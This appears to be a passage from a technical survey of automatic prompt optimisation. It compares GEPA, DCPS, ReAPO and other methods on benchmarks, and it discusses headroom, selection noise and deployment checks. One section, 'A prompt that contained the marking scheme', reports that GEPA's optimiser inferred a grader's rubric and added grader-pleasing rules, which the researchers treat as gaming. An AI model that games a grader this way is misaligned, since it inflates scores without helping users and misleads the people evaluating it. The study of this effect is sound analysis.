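Optimisers produce prompts of different lengths. Agrawal and colleagues found that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, whose prompts consist mostly of demonstrations. The difference was much smaller in Chen's runs with GPT-4.1 Mini, where GEPA's prompts averaged about 1,530 tokens and MIPROv2's about 1,840. A much simpler optimiser produced prompts averaging 360 tokens.

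### Sampling prompts and keeping the best

That optimiser is Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), which Chen built to find out how much the more elaborate methods add. Like APE, it has a model write prompts from a few training examples and keeps the prompt that scores best, without analysing failures. In each round, DCPS picks new examples at random and tests one prompt on a fixed set of 15 to 50 validation tasks. On HotpotQA, it ran for 20 rounds and used 1,020 rollouts. Each round took 50 validation runs and one request for a new prompt, which Chen also counts as a rollout.

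These are the scores with GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Benchmark | Unoptimised | GEPA | DCPS | GEPA's rollouts | DCPS's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
| HoVer | 40.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
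| Average | 50.20 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

DCPS and GEPA tied on average, but DCPS cost $7.70 per benchmark and GEPA cost $11.34. GEPA led by six points on HotpotQA and by almost five on LiveBench-Math. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA averaged 62.46 against 62.05 for DCPS, and led by four points on AIME.

The tie depends on the HoVer score in the table, which comes from a second run. DCPS first scored only 45.67 with 620 rollouts, so Chen reran it with about as many as GEPA had used. On the other five benchmarks, DCPS averaged one point less than GEPA with about a fifth of the rollouts. That is still a strong result for such a simple method, although each score comes from a single search and Chen doesn't treat the results as a ranking.

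A larger budget didn't always help DCPS. On HotpotQA, 6,120 rollouts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score to 63.67 but lowered Qwen3 8B's by a point. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score, a sign that the search had overfitted to its validation tasks.

Chen also applied the idea to StablePrompt, which uses the reinforcement-learning method PPO to train the model that writes the prompts. Leaving that model untrained made no clear difference on text classification, where it scored 77.1 against 76.7 with training. Training did raise scores by 1.8 points on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and by 2.3 points on a group of open-ended tasks. On classification, the untrained version took 4.83 hours against 3.97, but it cost $1.93 per run instead of $5.96 because it needed no memory for training and could use a cheaper GPU.

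### When the starting scores disagree

Unoptimised Qwen3 8B scored 27.33 on AIME-2025 in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments and 47.33 in Chen's. Its scores in the two sets of experiments also differ by 16 points on LiveBench-Math, but are within two points of each other on the four benchmarks that don't involve maths.

The limit on the model's output may explain this, though that is only a guess. Agrawal and colleagues allowed 16,384 tokens for the prompt and answer together, and a model that runs out of tokens partway through a long calculation scores nothing.

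Whatever the cause, the 20-point difference between the two set-ups is larger than GEPA's gain on AIME in either one, which was 4.67 points in the original experiments and 12 in Chen's. Chen's unoptimised model beat both the GEPA version (32.00) and the GRPO version (38.00) from the original comparison. If the original set-up cut answers short, part of GRPO's gain on AIME may have come from teaching the model to finish within the output limit, as training did in the *WHALE* experiments. A developer should therefore check settings such as the output limit before running an optimiser, and compare gains only within the same set-up.

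### One agent in place of a search algorithm

ReAPO, an optimiser by Dumitrescu and colleagues at the automation company UiPath, uses one agent for the whole search. The agent follows the written protocol described in the first section and has tools for inspecting the system, editing prompts, running tests, reading the results and keeping a log. When a system has several modules, the agent traces the data between them to find the prompt most responsible for a failure, whereas GEPA revises the modules in turn.

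ReAPO normally runs the system on the training set once at the start and once after each of five revisions. With 150 training tasks, this takes at most 6 × 150 = 900 rollouts. These are the totals for the same six benchmarks that Chen used:

| | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 23,619 | 4,512 |
| Tokens | 86.3 million | 26.4 million |
| API cost | $64.50 | $17.40 |
| Time, with GPT-5 as optimiser | 20 h 29 min | 5 h 20 min |

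The token counts and costs are for GPT-4.1 Mini as both target and optimiser, without cache discounts. GEPA works out at $10.75 per benchmark, close to Chen's figure, and ReAPO at $2.90. The saving was largest on AIME, where GEPA cost $17.70 and ReAPO $2.60.

Dumitrescu and colleagues averaged the test scores over five runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini in both roles, the 95 per cent confidence intervals of ReAPO and GEPA largely overlapped on five benchmarks, and GEPA scored higher on PUPA, at 93.0 to 91.4. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, ReAPO was clearly ahead on HoVer, AIME and PUPA.

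For the comparison with GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompts published by Agrawal and colleagues were retested. GEPA's AIME prompt scored 59.33 in the original paper but fell below ReAPO's 50.7 in the retest. Chen's new GEPA search reached only 48.00 on AIME. The original score therefore looks like a poor guide to what a developer can expect. The five test runs don't show how much the result would vary if the GEPA search were repeated.

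Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested five business tasks in which an agent uses tools. GPT-5 both performed the tasks and optimised the prompts. The two methods had similar budgets, so this comparison is about quality rather than cost. In a second version of the test, every attempt had to end with a submitted answer.

| Task | Unoptimised | GEPA | ReAPO | GEPA, forced answer | ReAPO, forced answer |
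|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim history | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 | 89.6 | 94.4 |
| Customer support triage | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Meeting management | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 | 72.1 | 92.3 |
| Product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 | 85.2 | 91.8 |

On the fifth task, writing database queries, ReAPO beat GEPA by 4.1 points in the first version. Neither method improved on the original prompt for customer support.

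ReAPO's loss on claim history shows a weakness of building each prompt revision on the previous one. An early revision told the agent to answer in plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some attempts ended without an answer to score. Every later revision inherited that instruction. GEPA keeps a pool of candidate prompts, so it could have gone back to another one. Forcing the agent to give an answer removed most of the damage and put ReAPO ahead. It also raised GEPA's score on product questions by 12 points.

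The optimiser's access to detailed results matters most on unfamiliar tasks. With GPT-5 as optimiser and GPT-4.1 Mini as target, showing the optimiser only the overall score reduced performance by less than one point on database queries and product questions. On meeting management, the score fell from 71.1 to 36.1, well below the 51.4 achieved with the unoptimised prompt. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already knew enough about the more common tasks to write good prompts without studying the failures. If so, public benchmarks make prompt optimisation look easier than it is on a company's own procedures.

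Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, tested a similar agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as many calls to the target model as GEPA. It beat GEPA on four benchmarks, by less than two points on three and by 11 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software-engineering tasks. A single search cost up to $20, more than ReAPO's six searches with GPT-4.1 Mini combined, so the choice of optimiser model can affect cost as much as the number of rollouts does.

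### Putting the prompt into service

An optimised prompt works with any model that accepts text, including models whose owners don't release the weights. Fine-tuning such a model depends on a service that the owner can withdraw. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would restrict the creation of new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. According to a company email quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can keep training until then. Their models will remain available until OpenAI retires the underlying base models.

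Developers can also store a prompt with the rest of an application's code. In 2026 OpenAI decided to close its service for storing reusable prompts, and its *Deprecations* page advises customers to move the text into their own code. Version control, which records changes to code, then keeps every earlier wording. If a new prompt causes trouble, the developer can restore the old one without loading a different model. ReAPO similarly saves each version with a label during the search so that the agent can go back to it.

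Developers can keep old versions of fine-tuned weights, as they can with prompts, and can remove a LoRA adapter without changing the base model. But to deploy fine-tuned weights, they need a server that can load the right ones for each task, while any number of prompts can share one unmodified model.

### Does a prompt survive a change of model?

A developer may have to replace a model because the provider retires it, or may want to because a better one appears. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether optimised prompts still help after such a change by optimising prompts with Qwen3 8B and using them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.00 points, from 53.03 to 62.03. Optimising directly for GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.19 points, so the transferred prompts gave about three-quarters of that gain. They also scored higher on average than the prompts that MIPROv2,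 TextGrad and Trace had optimised directly for GPT-4.1 Mini.

Half of the total gain came from HotpotQA, where the score rose by 27.67 points. GEPA's HotpotQA prompts describe what the system has already searched for and what is still missing, information that is useful to any model. On LiveBench-Math, the gain was only 1.11 points.

Dumitrescu and colleagues took prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 Mini and ran them on the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. On HoVer, where the unoptimised system scored 36.9, GEPA's prompts scored 49.9 and ReAPO's scored 53.5. On PUPA, GEPA's prompt had beaten ReAPO's with GPT-4.1 Mini, but with Qwen3.5-9B it scored 90.5 and ReAPO's scored 95.9. ReAPO's prompt set a strict rule about what could be sent to the outside model, and Qwen3.5-9B followed it more closely than GPT-4.1 Mini did. A prompt can therefore remain useful on a new model but no longer be the best choice.

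Text that helps one model can harm another. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All*, rewrote a library of skills for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, giving the same advice at three levels of detail. They tested each version on four sizes of Qwen3. The 4B model did best with the middle version, and the 14B and 32B models did best with the most detailed one. The 8B model did best with no skills. Without them, it often solved a task in a short series of actions, and the skills made it explore and deliberate more than it needed to.

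The paper's method, MASA, adapts the skills to each model. A stronger model rewrites the skills using a profile of the target model and a sample of its failures. MASA first improves the general advice, keeping only rewrites that help, and then searches separately for good advice on each type of task. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld tasks that each model completed.

| Model | No skills | Shared skills | One rewrite for the model | MASA |
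|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 17.1 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.1 | 25.0 | 27.1 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 37.9 | 42.1 | 44.3 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 65.7 |

The shared skills raised the scores of three of the models by three to five points and lowered the 8B model's score by seven. That drop is ten of 140 tasks, so chance could explain part of it, though the 8B model's score fell at all three levels of detail. MASA's large gains are weaker evidence that good text is model-specific, because the shared skills never went through a comparable search. Giving one model the skills that MASA produced for another would test this more directly.

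MASA needs hundreds to thousands of rollouts for each model, so a developer who changes models often would incur the search cost F each time. To avoid this, Yu and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite skills for a given target model in one step. On task types excluded from its training, the skills it rewrote beat the stronger model's single rewrites by 7 to 13 points on the three larger models.

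### Turning a skill into an adapter

Long skills are especially expensive for agents because an agent may receive the same text again at every step of a task. *LatentSkill* (2026) removes the text from the prompt by converting it into a LoRA adapter. A hypernetwork (a network that produces weights for another network) processes the skill once and generates the adapter. A factor α scales the adapter's correction to the weights, which controls how strongly the skill affects the model. The developer can remove or replace a skill by changing the adapter.

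Training the hypernetwork took two stages on eight H100 GPUs. In the first, it learned from about 171,000 skill documents to produce adapters that let the model reproduce each document or complete a shortened copy. In the second, it learned from 737 recorded tasks carried out by OpenAI's o3. The trained hypernetwork produces an adapter for each new skill in a single pass.

With Qwen3 8B on ALFWorld, putting the skill in the prompt gave a success rate of 52.9 per cent and used 1,210 input tokens per step. The adapter raised the success rate to 74.3 per cent and cut the input to 440 tokens per step, which reduces the total for a whole task from roughly 37,000 tokens to 12,500. On a set of question-answering tasks, the adapter raised accuracy from 32.6 to 35.6 per cent and used 72 per cent fewer tokens per step. Prompt caching would shrink the financial saving by making repeated text cheap,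 but the skill would still take up space in the model's input.

The hypernetwork also learned from o3's examples, so the higher scores don't show that adapters carry skills better than text does. A fairer comparison is with a model that was fine-tuned on the same examples and still had the skill in its prompt. That model scored far below *LatentSkill* on ALFWorld, at 53.6 per cent, but only 1.4 points below it on question answering, at 34.2 per cent. The tests supplied the correct skill for each task, so they didn't measure mistakes in choosing one.

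The adapter's strength also has to be set carefully. At α = 1.2, the ALFWorld success rate fell to 22.9 per cent, about half the model's rate with no skill. The method requires access to the model's weights and a hypernetwork trained for that particular model, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't adopt it.

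## When does prompt optimisation bring no real gain?

A search can't improve a score if no better prompt exists, which may be why neither GEPA nor ReAPO gained anything on UiPath's customer support task. Headroom is how far a model's score could rise by changing only the text it is given. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, write it as

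H = s_max − s_base,

where s_base is the score with the current prompt and s_max is the best score that any text could produce with the same weights, settings and metric. Nobody can measure s_max directly. A better prompt shows that H is at least as large as the improvement, but a failed search doesn't show that H is zero, because it may have missed something.

### What is the model missing?

*Compile as Hypothesis* (Yang and Li, 2026) sorts headroom by the cause of the model's errors. Knowledge headroom exists when the model lacks a fact or an ability. Physical headroom exists when a limit on input or output cuts the work short. Protocol headroom exists when the model can do the task but misreads an instruction or answers in the wrong format. Yang and Li argue that prompt optimisation can fix only protocol errors. If they are right, the first two kinds aren't headroom by Giummarra and colleagues'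 definition, since no text would raise the score.

To test the output limit, Yang and Li allowed qwen3.8-flash, a reasoning model from Alibaba, only 150 tokens per answer. Its score fell to 0.15, and all six methods they tried, including GEPA, stayed at the lowest score the grader gives.

Yang and Li used two sets of expert questions to test whether prompt optimisation helps when a model lacks knowledge. On a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, every method got two or three of 30 test questions right. GEPA's prompts contained rules about chemical notation and physics drawn from the training questions, but these didn't help with new ones. On 190 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GEPA ran for 28 iterations without accepting a new prompt. The unoptimised prompt scored 0.873, and 0.886 when they ran it again.

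These results fit the theory that missing knowledge was the cause but don't establish it, because nobody tested whether supplying the missing facts improved the answers. Stating facts in a prompt helps when many tasks depend on the same facts, such as a company's product codes, but helps much less on an exam where each question needs a different fact.

Some other tests left almost no room for improvement. Qwen3.8-flash solved all 60 AIME problems and scored 0.977 on extracting information from contracts. On financial analysis, where it scored about 0.67, GEPA raised the score by only 0.0024.

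The searches were also small. By default, Yang and Li used five development tasks, eight validation tasks, 20 test tasks and a nominal search budget of 8, whereas Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA at least 1,839 rollouts. With 20 test tasks, one task can move the average by five points, so these null results can't rule out moderate gains.

### A prompt that contained the marking scheme

GEPA did produce a large gain in one of Yang and Li's tests, on financial analysis with OpenAI's gpt-6. They report the gain as 0.14, but the two scores they print beside it differ by 0.19. Their later tests of the same prompt explain the discrepancy.

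| Prompt | Score | Lead over the unoptimised prompt (0.7039) |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompt, first test | 0.8914 | 0.188 |
| The same prompt, tested again | 0.8441 | 0.140 |
| The same prompt without its style rules | 0.8092 | 0.105 |

GEPA's optimiser model inferred the style rules from the grader's scores. It received a separate score for each aspect of the failed answers, which was enough to infer much of the rubric: the summary had to follow one of two templates, metrics had to appear under particular names, and violations scored zero. Deleting these rules lowered the score by 0.035, which Yang and Li count as gaming. They count the remaining 0.105 of the gain as real improvement.

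That division is unreliable, because the unchanged prompt's score differed by 0.047 between two tests, more than the effect of deleting the rules. Whether rubric reconstruction counts as reward hacking also depends on what the rubric is for. If the company's software needs a summary in one of those templates, the optimiser has found a real requirement. If the template matters only for the grader's score, the improvement doesn't help the user.

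### Formats that a model can produce but doesn't

Yang and Li didn't test protocol headroom separately on a real model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. They ran six optimisers three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and 49 per cent of the 72 runs scored below the unoptimised prompt. This is about what one would expect if the new prompts were, on average, no better or worse than the old one.

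The exception was HelpSteer2, which requires a structured assessment in JSON. Haiku can write JSON but tended to answer in prose. All six methods improved Haiku's average score on this task, by up to 6.8 points. On the other three tasks, which accept free-form text, the best method gained 0.6 to 1.1 points.

The tasks that benefited also depended on the model. With Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved results on HelpSteer2, while four improved them on Feedback-Bench, where only one had helped Haiku. A developer therefore can't tell from the task description how much room there is for improvement.

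The same researchers also tested whether prompts in a two-agent system need joint optimisation. They ran all 100 combinations of ten prompts for each agent, on 30 questions per task. Choosing the best pair gained at most 3.3 points over choosing each agent's best prompt separately, and no interaction between the prompts was statistically significant. A sample of 30 questions could miss a modest interaction, and longer chains may behave differently. In *MAS-PromptBench*, a multi-agent benchmark, GEPA improved single agents on all five tasks, but its effects on multi-agent systems ranged from large gains to severe drops.

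### Two reasoning models, two benchmarks

Giummarra and colleagues ran larger tests than Yang and Li, using 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. They compared four kinds of prompt on two open reasoning models: a one-line prompt, GEPA's prompt, a prompt containing a skill written by the optimiser SkillOpt, and a prompt written by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the changes for both optimisers.

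| Benchmark and model | One line | GEPA | SkillOpt | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.828 | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.852 | 0.908 | 0.856 | 0.872 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3.8-27B | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.753 | 0.794 |

GEPA's gains on MATH-500 are statistically significant for both models, even after correction for the number of comparisons. On HotpotQA, nothing beat the prompt "Answer the question using the provided paragraphs. Reply with the short answer only." With Qwen, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged. Ten paragraphs were supplied with each question, so, as in Zhou and Cheng's tests, a prompt couldn't improve the search for articles.

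The gain on MATH-500 doesn't mean the models got better at maths. Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem on which DeepSeek's result changed. GEPA's prompt turned 18 wrong answers into right ones and four right answers into wrong ones. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously used up its 4,096 tokens without giving an answer. In the other six, it had given an answer equivalent to the correct one but in a form the grader rejected, such as 106 instead of 106°. The researchers found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected demonstrably faulty reasoning, though the 12 empty answers left no reasoning to inspect.

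Those 12 answers suggest that a prompt can help with an output limit when the limit is generous and the model wastes part of it. GEPA's instruction to output only the final answer cut DeepSeek's average output from 1,104 tokens to 727, but no wording will fit a long calculation into 150 tokens.

Each search ran once, so these results don't show how often GEPA would find an equally good prompt. An earlier attempt with Qwen, disrupted by server failures, raised the MATH-500 score from 0.804 to 0.852.

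SkillOpt did worst on HotpotQA. With Qwen, its one accepted edit raised the score on the 100 tasks used for selection from 0.620 to 0.776, but the test score fell from 0.822 to 0.789. With DeepSeek, the accepted edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points and lowered the test score by 6.2. This edit told the model to include qualifiers, for example "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the grader expected "8,211".

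### How luck looks like progress

A short calculation shows how large a lead luck alone can produce. Suppose k new prompts are all as good as the seed, and the difference between a new prompt's score and the seed's on a single task has standard deviation σ. The average difference over n tasks then has a standard error of σ/√n.

Let Zᵢ be the luck of prompt i, measured in standard errors, and treat it as a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. For any positive number t,

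exp(t · E[max Z]) ≤ E[exp(t · max Z)] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t · Zᵢ)] = k · exp(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential function curves upwards, and the second because the largest term in a sum of positive numbers can't exceed the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max Z] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k). The luckiest prompt's expected lead is therefore at most

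(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k).

Giummarra and colleagues use (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k) as a rough estimate of selection noise. In DeepSeek's HotpotQA search, σ was 0.181, n was 100 and k was 9. The standard error is therefore 0.0181, and multiplying it by √(2 ln 9), about 2.10, gives an estimate of 3.8 points. GEPA's best prompt gained only 1.3 points in validation, well within what luck could produce, and scored slightly below the seed in the test.

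The formula overestimates the noise when k is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives a factor of 1.67 for four candidates, while the exact value for independent candidates is 1.03. For nine candidates the exact factor is about 1.49, which lowers the estimate to 2.7 points. Giummarra and colleagues' simulation gave a median of 2.6 points. The observed 1.3 points is below all of these estimates.

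On MATH-500 with DeepSeek, GEPA and SkillOpt both gained 6.0 points in validation. The formula gives 3.4 points for GEPA, whose gain held up on the test. It gives 8.3 points for SkillOpt, which selected on only 50 tasks and lost almost all of its gain on the test.

A gain larger than the estimate can still be false. SkillOpt's 15.6-point gain with Qwen on HotpotQA seems too large to be luck alone. But the starting score was 0.620 on the selection tasks and 0.822 on the test tasks, and that difference is also larger than chance would explain with 100 tasks. Conditions during the search may have differed from those in the test, so the edit could have fixed a problem that existed only during the search.

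Hu and Tang measured how misleading validation scores can be. They used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3.5-4B with validation sets of 16 or 256 tasks, and also tested the prompts on 600 other tasks. They averaged each gain over five runs.

| Task | Gain on 16 validation tasks | Gain on 600 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TREC (sorting questions by type) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

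With 256 validation tasks, the reported and real gains differed by at most three points. The larger set made the reported gains more accurate but didn't help GEPA find better prompts, partly because validation used up rollouts that could have gone into more rewriting. MIPROv2 did benefit on TREC, where its real gain rose from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

An optimiser also needs differences between prompts that are large enough to detect. *p1* splits the variation in scores into variation between prompts and variation between repeated answers to the same problem. The prompts mattered more on IFBench, while on AIME chance variation between answers hid the small differences between prompts.

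Adding more AIME problems didn't help, because different prompts worked better on different problems and the effects cancelled out. *p1* instead trains on a few problems where the prompt's wording strongly affects the results. Two problems were enough to find a prompt that also helped on other reasoning benchmarks. The AIME results may therefore reflect a weak signal as well as limited room for improvement.

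### A fall of 28 points

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a much worse result. The seed prompt scored 62.4 per cent on a set of arithmetic problems that the paper calls GSM8K-Hard, while GEPA's prompts scored 34.0 per cent. The experiment used 30 training problems, 50 test problems and the older model GPT-4o mini, with three iterations per search and five runs. Singh attributes the fall to overfitting, because with so few examples a cluster of similar failures can push the prompt towards a narrow strategy.

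The fall may not have been this large. Singh wrote a new version of GEPA for the experiment instead of using the official one. The official version keeps the seed prompt in its pool, so it would return a much worse prompt only if the validation scores were badly wrong. Elsewhere, the paper puts the seed prompt's accuracy at about 33 per cent, and its log of one GEPA run starts at 33.3 per cent on the training problems. If the seed scored 33 per cent under the conditions in which GEPA ran, the final score of 34.0 per cent is almost no change.

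Singh's comparison with fixed prompts is more useful. Without any search, a general request to reason step by step scored 68.0 per cent and a structured prompt for maths scored 70.0 per cent. Singh's own optimiser, also called MAGE, scored 46.4 per cent.

### Do stronger models leave less to gain?

Prompt optimisation may have less room to improve results as models get better at following instructions without help. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) supports this for one kind of rewriting, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote prompts containing 20 instructions for nine target models from three companies. Models that had followed the original instructions less reliably tended to gain more, although the very weakest gained less. The strongest models gained little or nothing. GPT-5.5 improved by 4.0 points, while Claude Opus lost 2.0 and Gemini Pro lost 1.0.

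The trend doesn't hold everywhere. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 optimisation runs on chess puzzles with eight models. Four models made significant gains, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. GPT-4o mini, one of the oldest of the eight, made none.

A real gain may also be too small to matter if a better model is available. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented citations, used GEPA to improve Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 with the original prompt still caught far more invented citations than the improved Haiku, with a similar false alarm rate.

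### Could better searches have succeeded?

Some of these failures stem from how the researchers ran the search. In Yang and Li's experiments, one method began by applying general rules about the target model to the prompt, which lowered the prompt's score by between 0.2 and 0.53 before the search started. On financial analysis, three of the six runs they list ended near 0.13, compared with 0.67 for the unoptimised prompt. The search budget was small, so recovery from such a low starting score was unlikely.

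More often, optimisation looks good because the seed prompt was weak. In Hu and Tang's experiments, Qwen3.5-4B gained 37 to 39 points on TREC by rewriting a one-sentence prompt, and nearly all of that gain came from the first rewrite. When they restarted from a competent prompt, accuracy rose by 12.5 points on the 16 tasks used for selection but fell by 2.2 points on other tasks. In a pilot, Giummarra and colleagues gave GEPA a carefully written HotpotQA prompt, and it returned the prompt unchanged after almost ten hours.

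Poor feedback is a stronger explanation for some failures. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. The agent's score on new topics rose by 0.075 when the optimiser model received separate comments on links, relevance and factual support, but fell by 0.021 when it received only the total score. Each figure averages only two searches, but the result suggests that some reported failures would disappear with better feedback. Zhang and colleagues tested neither GEPA nor TextGrad, so their coin-flip result may not extend to methods that use detailed written criticism.

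Even the successful version gained much less on test tasks than on validation tasks. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, the gain was 0.202 on 24 validation tasks and 0.079 on 500 test tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but memorisation probably doesn't explain the gap, because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those exact questions. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small set with an unreliable grader.

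Small budgets don't explain every failure either. GEPA found no improvement in Giummarra and colleagues' HotpotQA searches, although each search used 1,220 rollouts. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), 80 rollouts were enough for GEPA to raise a small coding model's success rate from 45.7 to 53.2 per cent. In that study, a program checked each attempt and gave GEPA precise errors, many of which involved rules that a prompt could state.

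### Checks before deployment

A developer can find out fairly cheaply whether a search is worth running, and whether to trust its result:

1. **Read a sample of failures.** Count the answers that ran out of tokens, used the wrong format or lacked a fact. Raising the output limit or adding a search tool may solve more than a new prompt would.
2. **Write a good prompt by hand.** In Lumer and colleagues' study, a prompt containing only the general rules that GEPA had found recovered about 57 per cent of the gain. Optimisation should have to beat a prompt like this, not just a single line.
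3. **Try a few alternatives first.** Zhang and colleagues suggest testing 10 to 20 candidate prompts on 20 questions, for about $5, and optimising only if the best one gains more than two points. That threshold is too low for such a small test. With σ at 0.181, ten prompts no better than the original would produce a best apparent gain of about six points. Retesting the winner on new questions guards against this.
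4. **Keep a test set that the optimiser never uses.** Hu and Tang found that 64 such tasks removed the average bias from the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. Detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred tasks. If tasks share a topic or source document, the whole group belongs on one side of the split.
5. **Compare the old and new prompts at the same time.** Yang and Li saw the score of an unchanged GPQA prompt drop from about 0.87 to 0.65 within 48 hours, apparently because the provider had changed something. They also caught a gateway switching to a different model during outages. Alternating the two prompts and recording the model's name with every answer protects against both problems.
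6. **Repeat the search.** Lumer and colleagues' three searches gained 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112 on the test set, so a single run would have given a poor idea of the typical gain.
7. **Read the new prompt and delete anything suspicious.** Memorised answers and rules that matter only to the grader should come out before a final test. If the remaining prompt doesn't clearly beat the original, the original is cheaper to run.

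## Why might one block of instructions fail to carry a multi-step procedure?

Many of the benchmarks in the previous sections need only a few model calls. A business procedure can take many more, with checks and exceptions along the way. Suppose an insurer wants a model to handle claims for theft and water damage in the home, using tools to look up policies and make offers. Each claim goes through twelve steps:

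1. Confirm the customer's identity.
2. Check that the policy was in force on the date of the loss.
3. Record what happened.
4. Classify the claim as theft or water damage.
5. Theft: get the police reference number. Water damage: find the source of the leak.
6. Theft: list the stolen items. Water damage: confirm that the leak has stopped.
7. Theft: check for forced entry. Water damage: check for slow wear, which the policy excludes.
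8. Look for earlier claims for the same loss.
9. Value the loss.
10. Subtract the part that the customer has to pay.
11. Make an offer.
12. Record the decision and the reasons for it.

The one exception is that if the loss is worth more than £10,000, a senior handler must approve the offer before the customer sees it. A flat prompt gives the model all twelve steps, both branches and the exception on every call.

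### How small errors add up

If the model gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and errors are independent, it gets all twelve steps right on 0.97¹² ≈ 69 per cent of claims. At 99 per cent per step, the figure rises to 89 per cent. Getting 95 per cent of claims completely right would require about 99.6 per cent accuracy at every step.

In *STAGE*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw something similar when they tested agents at the Canadian bank BMO on a procedure for handling customers' disputes. On the longest cases, three models with the whole policy in one prompt carried out 46 to 70 per cent of the required operations, but no run got everything right.

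Errors are only approximately independent, because some cases are harder than others. Luo and colleagues also used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with written policies. GPT-5.6 Luna, an inexpensive OpenAI model, solved 45.8 per cent of the telecoms cases per run. If its failures were spread evenly and at random, it would solve about 10 per cent of cases in all three runs, but it solved 32.5 per cent. Errors within a claim may cluster in the same way. A model that made no errors on four-fifths of claims and got 85 per cent of steps right on the rest would still average 97 per cent per step, and it would get 83 per cent of claims completely right.

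One error can also cause others. If the model classifies a theft as water damage at step 4, steps 5 to 7 will be wrong too. For the multiplication to be exact, each step's reliability must be measured only on claims where every earlier step was correct.

A flat prompt could make individual steps less reliable because its instructions compete for the model's attention, many are irrelevant to the current claim, and nothing forces the model to follow them in order. Optimising the prompt may also delete rules that worked, and a single score per claim doesn't show the optimiser which step went wrong.

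### Too many instructions at once

A real claims procedure may contain hundreds of rules. In IFScale, a 2025 benchmark, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 specified words. The best of the 20 models tested followed only 68 per cent of the instructions when there were 500, according to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026).

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, between 10 and 160 rules about matters such as length and required words. By 80 rules, the share of answers that kept every rule had fallen to zero for all five models, whether the rules came as a list, a table, plain lines or prose. The models may still have kept most of the rules, because a model that kept each one 95 per cent of the time would keep all 80 in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers.

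Rules can also interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a limit on line length in 99 per cent of programs when it was the only style rule, but in 20 per cent when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97 to 2 per cent. Those models are now old, but compounding cannot explain the drops, because the figures measure compliance with a single rule.

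These tests apply every rule to the same answer, but a claims handler needs only a few rules at each step. Supplying the rules one step at a time should therefore help with a procedure, but it can't help with a letter that has to satisfy 80 rules at once.

Length alone is probably not the problem. Eliav's models recalled facts from a supplied text almost perfectly up to about 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is much longer than most written procedures. Being in the middle of a short list doesn't seem to make an instruction harder to follow either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position in lists of ten instructions.

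### Instructions for the wrong branch

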